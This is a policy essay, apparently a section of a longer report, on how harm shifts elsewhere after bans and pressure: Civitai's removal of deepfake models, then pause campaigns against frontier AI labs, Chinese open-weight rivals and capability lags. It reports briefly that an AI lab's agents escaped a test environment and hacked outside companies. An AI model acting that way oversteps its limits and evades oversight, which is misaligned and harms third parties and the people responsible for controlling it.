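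In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) counted 23,947 image models, spread across eight sites, that were advertised for purposes the main hosting sites prohibit or restrict. On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, uploads spiked from Civitai to CivArchive, a site that tracks copies of models and has no published content policy. In May 2026, 997 of the counted models that Civitai had removed were still available through CivArchive.

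This was mostly copying, although Wang and colleagues call it a migration. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. Only 935 of the 23,947 models were for depicting real people, so the study is better evidence about banned content in general than about this ban.

Digital goods also differ from timber or beef because one saved file can serve any number of people. The re-uploads can therefore undo much of a ban at almost no cost. But saved copies only preserve what people could already do, so they reduce the ban's benefit without making the harm worse than it was before the ban.

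CivArchive relies largely on Hugging Face to store its files, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to just 424 accounts. Hugging Face could remove many of these copies if it looked for them.

Many users also moved to Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai. In July 2025 it too restricted depictions of real celebrities under pressure from payment companies. A commercial replacement may need the same card networks as the site it replaces, so payment companies can put pressure on it too. Such pressure has much less effect on free archives and anonymous forums.

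### Whether the abuse moved as well

A model's reappearance elsewhere doesn't show how many people use it. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 282,154 posts from a discussion on the anonymous forum 4chan about making sexual images of real people. Mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, and the paper suggests that activity may have moved to 4chan after Civitai's ban. But its data begin on 9 June, more than two weeks after the ban, so they can't be compared with mentions before it.

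The best measurement comes from Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), who studied what happened on three sites, including 4chan, after two other events that spring, in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for fake sexual videos, shut down after losing a service provider.

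The study compared sections for fake or AI-generated sexual images with a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, chosen because it had followed a similar path beforehand. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards.

| Section | Extra posts a week | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes and AI | 737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | 103 | 0.020 |
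| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | 0.100 |

The 4chan result had the lowest p-value possible with so few sections to compare. In a sample of first posts from that board, 86 percent asked for sexual images of real people. Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and for celebrities, showed no significant change.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between sites. Their results are good evidence that activity on the sites they studied didn't fall, but weaker evidence that it moved there from other sites. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week on average. The increase on Website A alone was more than five times that, so most of it probably wasn't activity displaced from MrDeepfakes, unless MrDeepfakes had become much busier before it closed.

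Better tools could explain part of the growth. The comparison assumes that AI images would have followed the same path as other pornography, but image and video generators were improving quickly. Website A also began to pull away from its comparison group in March, before either event. Because the study period ran to the end of September, the estimates may include effects of Civitai's ban.

The abuse continued at a large scale in early 2026. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos posted on 4chan's request board in 41 days. About 56 percent showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies. Some of that difference comes from where researchers looked, since MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities as targets. But the difference also suggests that Civitai's ban could have only a limited effect,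 because people who want fake images of a classmate or colleague don't depend on a public library of celebrity models and had already downloaded the free models they use.

A well-known company can also be the source of the harm. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That is over a hundred times as many items as they found on the 4chan board in 41 days, although the two counts use different definitions. Users of a mainstream product don't need to find an archive or learn to run a model, so restricting such products may prevent more abuse than the survival of specialist sites suggests.

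### Higher costs for users, and a new law

Civitai's ban made some things harder. In July 2025 a 4chan user complained that people now had to make their own private celebrity models, and that models of two celebrities were impossible to find. Several guides with links to tools and models, which Medeiros and colleagues had found, later stopped working. Getting images from other users was also hard, since only 62 of 17,702 requests received a reply with an image or a tool. The researchers' automated labels miss some replies, so the true number is probably higher, but most requests clearly failed.

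Some users responded by learning to make the images themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had previously been in contact with someone who taught others how to make them. The ban may therefore have discouraged casual users while pushing more determined ones to learn skills that don't depend on any website, but nobody has measured which effect was larger.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers more than a hosting site's policy because it also applies to people and websites that don't need a payment company. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, three days before Civitai announced its ban. Civitai cited new laws as one reason for the ban, so in this case the law helped cause the withdrawal.

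The Act punishes people who publish the images, but not those who share models or teach others to use them. Some 4chan users told each other they had little to fear from it. Since 19 May 2026, websites have had to remove images at a victim's request, but all three forum studies had finished collecting data by then, so they can't show whether this requirement reduces the abuse.

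## Pressure on frontier AI labs and the developers it does not reach

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes one harmful use of AI. Some campaigners want to go much further and stop companies from training more powerful models, at least until someone knows how to make them safe. They mostly target OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best-known frontier labs, whose models are among the most capable. But some of the strongest rival models come from Chinese companies that these campaigns hardly affect. Many of these rival models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, alter them and run them on suitable hardware.

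Campaigners worry that people will misuse AI, for instance in cyberattacks, and that humans will lose control of it. Leakage may affect these two risks differently. A criminal needs only a model capable enough for the task, which may be an older one, whereas the danger of losing control is probably greatest with the most capable models.

### Who is pressing the labs

In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race planned rallies outside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its one demand was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if all the other labs do the same (SFist, 2026). On 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026). Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) gives the condition as covering every major lab "in the world". Trazzi, an organiser,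 said explicitly that this includes China.

On 20 October, a broader coalition called Irreplaceable organised walkouts across 50 American cities and campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and union leaders had launched the nonprofit in August. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen protesters at OpenAI. They addressed their demand to Congress as much as to the company.

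Other groups target the labs' reputations. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on areas such as risk testing, governance and openness. In a summary, the institute (2026) describes the index's purpose as "creating reputational pressure", which makes the index a form of market campaign.

Staff may have more influence than either. By late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording, so it was partly the company's own lobbying.

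### What the labs promised and what they took back

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Stop the AI Race says on its event page, quoted by SFist, that a conditional pause was the main demand of its protest at Google DeepMind four months earlier. This is the most specific claim that a protest won a concession from a frontier lab, but it comes from the organisers, and Hassabis may have held the view anyway.

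In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Axios traces the industry's change of tone mainly to the labs' own disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. Events like these would probably have alarmed executives even without protests.

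The promises also require little for now. The Future of Life Institute points out that each would take effect only if well-resourced labs in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on terms that others could verify. None of the promises defines what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as voluntary safeguards eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

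Anthropic's case is the best documented. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy tied each capability level to safeguards that would keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

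The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the leakage argument almost in full. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises the second only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. But Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It therefore weakened a commitment because it forecast leakage, before anyone had observed any leakage from that commitment.

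In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change but would rather see Anthropic retreat from its old promise openly than break it quietly later. That seems fair, although campaigners may also infer from an open retreat that a pledge they win from one lab may last only until a competitor catches up.

### Developers that criticism hardly touches

The table shows the institute's overall grades for July 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies, and the scores run from 0 to 4.3.

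| Company | Parent company's country | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | No |
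| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | No |

The three labs that face most of the protests have the three highest scores. Pressure may have improved their conduct, or companies interested in safety may attract campaigners who think they will listen. The scores also partly measure openness. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice, so a developer that ignores Western critics would score badly even if it ran a careful safety programme in private.

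Companies outside China can also ignore criticism. The three Chinese firms average 0.74, while xAI and Mistral average 0.49. When a reporter asked xAI about the previous edition of the index, the company sent what looked like an automated reply, "Legacy media lies", according to LexisNexis. It then fell from fourth place to seventh, and for the first time it didn't return the survey. xAI sells its Grok chatbot to the public, so campaigners could attack its brand, but this would only help them if the company cared about the damage.

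None of the three Chinese firms had published a safety framework, and the reviewers thought the firms' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, isn't in the index. The institute chose companies partly from a ranking of models in April, three months before Moonshot released its strongest model up to then.

### How many months behind?

How much harm could move to these developers depends partly on how good their models are. Most estimates express this as a lag, the time since the best American or closed models (those with private weights) were equally good. The research group Epoch AI tracks this lag in *Open-weight models*. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, measured it for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla. *How far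 behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open and closed models | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | 8 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Chinese open models and American models | 4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber skills | 6 to 7 |
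| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Open and closed models, public tests | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Open and closed models, private tests | 8 to 10 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 looked about two months behind on the results DeepSeek reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's set, which includes tests that outsiders cannot see in advance. Developers can pick the tests that suit them, and questions from public tests can end up in training data. The private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

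CAISI combined its results with a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The chance that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then rescaled ability so that a gap of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. A lag of eight months can be the difference between a model that is unreliable at a job and one that can be trusted with it.

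The lag also changes over time. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). By October, its successor was fourth in one general ranking, three points behind the best American model, and a DeepSeek model was second in a cybersecurity ranking, according to 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026). A month later, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months. These figures all compare models that outsiders can test, and the American labs have kept some of their strongest models to themselves, so their true lead may be longer.

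### Has any harm moved yet?

Users can leave a lab that slows down or restricts its models, and they already switch between models for price and quality. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing power (Krywko 2026, *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's bet on frontier models could lose ground to a cheaper, open alternative. These users wanted a good or cheap model, and no protest had taken one away from them, so this is not leakage from campaigns. A lab's limits have led to switching in military contracts, but switching in response to a campaign for a pause is only a prediction.

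Download counts would not show how much each model is used, because a company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated test may download the same file every night. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, finds that use is heavily concentrated in a few of the many models available, so people would turn to fewer alternatives than a long list suggests.

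In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its newly released Fable 5 model, citing national security. Comparing traffic to rival models before and after the order would have shown which models users switched to, though perhaps not which they would choose during a longer pause. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Developers might also work under another legal system. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot already do, and their work limits what a campaign in San Francisco can achieve. It isn't leakage from that campaign, because they were in China long before the protests. No frontier lab is known to have moved its training abroad to escape campaigners, so this kind of displacement is also a prediction.

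People worry most about leakage through copying, because published weights leave no seller to pressure. The joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot, its developer, planned to publish the weights a few days later. Once a developer publishes weights, anyone can remove whatever safeguards remain, and the developer can't take the copies back.

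The same test shows how much a lag can matter, though a model that is months behind can still be good enough to do harm. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts to write an exploit, while the best models did so in about 20. But it completed the whole simulated attack once in ten tries, against a network with no active defenders. By October, researchers at Epoch AI had used Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

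Moonshot has published its model's weights, and people copied Civitai's celebrity models after a ban. But no one has observed a developer publishing frontier weights because campaigners had restrained another developer. Krywko gives a commercial reason for Moonshot's decision, which is that other firms could then run the model on their own computers.

### Where the comparison with commodities breaks down

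Because copying a model costs almost nothing, leakage could approach or exceed 90 percent, as with police software. Leakage from a short pause might also outlast the pause, because released weights stay available permanently, whereas a soy buyer can reverse its decision the next season.

Running a copy of a large model requires scarce hardware. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Serving many users requires a large number of advanced chips, which few companies own and which the United States tries to keep from China. Moonshot could copy its model at no cost, but it still couldn't meet demand and turned customers away. In the short run, the supply of AI services may therefore grow slowly when demand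 rises, more like the supply of farmland than that of software.

A weaker model is also an imperfect substitute. According to Interconnects, people keep paying for the best closed models because these keep making more valuable tasks possible, but they switch to an open model once it can do a given job much more cheaply. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation. Leakage should therefore be high for work that open models already do well and low for work that only frontier models can do. This is reassuring about the dangers of new capabilities, but less so about scams or simple hacking.

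Leakage could even be negative, because followers learn from the leaders. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed attributes the possible nine-month lag partly to a crackdown on distillation and partly to export controls on chips. If losing access to the leaders' models slows followers down, a slowdown by the leaders should too, since there would be less new to copy. Followers could still learn from models already released, and they have their own researchers, so the effect might be modest and take a while to appear.

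In a hypothetical example, criminals would use a leading lab's new model for 1,000 serious cyberattacks in a year. Under pressure, the lab holds the model back. Some of the criminals give up, and the others carry out 300 attacks with a weaker open model. The leakage rate is 300 / 1,000, or 30 percent.

But the open model already has other users, who would have carried out 800 attacks with it anyway. If its developer can no longer learn from the leading lab and the model improves more slowly, those users might carry out only 400. If the developer instead wins the lab's customers, buys more chips and improves the model faster, they might carry out 1,700.

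| What happens to the open model | Attacks by criminals who switched | Change in attacks by other users | Leakage rate | Net attacks avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300 | 0 | 30% | 700 |
| It improves more slowly | 300 | −400 | −10% | 1,100 |
| It improves faster | 300 | +900 | 120% | −200 |

The criminals who switched account for the same 300 attacks in every row. Whether the pressure helped depends on how it affected the rival's pace of improvement, which no one has measured well. Soy has no close equivalent to this effect, because a Bolivian farmer doesn't become more productive by watching Brazilians grow soy, or less productive when the Brazilians stop.

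### Would pressure hand over the lead?

Critics of a slowdown expect an outcome like the one in the last row of the table. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear losing their lead in AI to China. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) say that a company that slowed down alone would risk falling behind less cautious rivals, which is why staff want the government to hold everyone to the same rules.

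Leakage matters here only if frontier AI is dangerous, and some critics reject that premise. The Internet Governance Project (2026) answered Anthropic's June proposal by noting that humans are still around three years after the first well-known call for a pause, and that unemployment remains low. The absence of a disaster so far is weak evidence that models with new capabilities are safe, and low unemployment has little bearing on cyberattacks.

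Pause advocates answer the fear about China by saying they aren't asking anyone to stop alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* illustrates this with an imaginary debate where the opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause that the supporter never proposed. It quotes David Krueger, a computer scientist who spoke at the protests, as wanting company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world. PauseAI's *FAQ* says the group is "primarily" asking for an international treaty, which China would have to sign.

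This is a good answer for Stop the AI Race, because a pledge that takes effect only when every major lab has joined can't push development elsewhere. The pledge also prevents no harm until then, so its value lies in making an agreement more likely. The answer works less well for the October walkouts. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* uses the slogan "Freeze AI Now", with no condition about other countries, and lists Stop the AI Race among its partners. If Congress froze American development and no other country followed, the critics' question about China would need a direct answer.

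Part of that answer is that the labs under pressure are the ones at the frontier. Suppose the leading American labs are eight months ahead and all stop for six. Even if Chinese developers continue at full speed, they end up two months behind, and nobody has built anything more capable than what existed at the start. If they slow to half speed because they have less to copy, they end up five months behind. In a year-long pause, followers at full speed would take the lead after eight months, or after four if Epoch AI's general estimate is right. A short pause by all the leaders therefore carries much less risk than an open-ended one, though it uses up a lead they might need more later, when the models are more dangerous.

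The calculation fails if only one lab stops, because its nearest rivals are other American labs. Anthropic made this point in June, writing that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*). Leakage would therefore go first to another lab in San Francisco, where campaigners can protest the same day. This is a reason to press the labs together, and to worry about xAI, which has the chips and the customers but is less sensitive to criticism.

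Axios calls the labs' position a prisoner's dilemma. In the strict version of that game, each player would rather carry on even if everyone else stopped. The labs describe a more hopeful situation, in which each would stop if it were sure the others would too. Their public statements can't show which description is right, because a lab that intended to cheat would make the same promise, so much depends on verification. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* argues that the belief that nobody can stop the race is a major reason no one tries. This is plausible if the labs mean what they say, since each is then waiting for the others, but confidence that the race can be stopped would not be enough to persuade a lab that wants to win no matter what.

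By September the labs themselves were asking governments, rivals and outside bodies to restrain the whole field, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). So the labs and the protesters now agree more about what a pause would require than the marches suggest.

### Developers that answer to a state

A Chinese developer may have little to fear from a campaign in California, but it must comply with Chinese regulations. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to undergo a security assessment and register before they offer services that could influence public opinion. Chinese firms have been bound by such rules for longer than most American ones. But the measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't protect a foreign company from someone who has downloaded a model's weights.

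In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from either firm, and its reviewers said that, as a strategy for the most extreme risks, the firms' deference to government guidance was "complete passivity". The criticism is fair, but this deference also means they would have no policy of their own to defend if the government changed its guidance.

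It is uncertain whether the Chinese government wants to restrain its AI developers. Euronews (2026) reports that China has cooperated on AI safety diplomacy while building its own standards and alliances, and that its public stance favours openness over restraint. Astral Codex Ten's imaginary supporter argues that China has more reason than America to accept a pause because it is losing the race. That argument is less convincing after Kimi K3 than it was in March, because a country that expects to catch up within months gives up more by pausing.

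The United States and China did begin talking about AI in the autumn. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' report on the "super intelligence" dialogue. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The Chinese account included a reference to keeping AI under human control. None of this limits what any developer may train. It is at most an early step towards something like the agreement that put every tuna fleet in the eastern Pacific under the same limits.

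An AI agreement would be harder to reach than that one. LawAI argues that even arms control is a poor model, because a country that builds fewer weapons can spend the money on something else, while a country that builds less AI also gives up much of the benefit to medicine or industry. LawAI therefore proposes that the two countries run a leading research lab together. China's Fudan University, in its reading of Anthropic's June proposal, agrees that any meaningful pause would need both the United States and China.

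If both governments did agree, they could reach Moonshot and xAI equally, whatever either company thought of its critics. They could not recall model weights that developers had already published. For those models, they would have to rely on controlling the chips needed to run them at scale and on better defences against the attacks that a single copy can already carry out.
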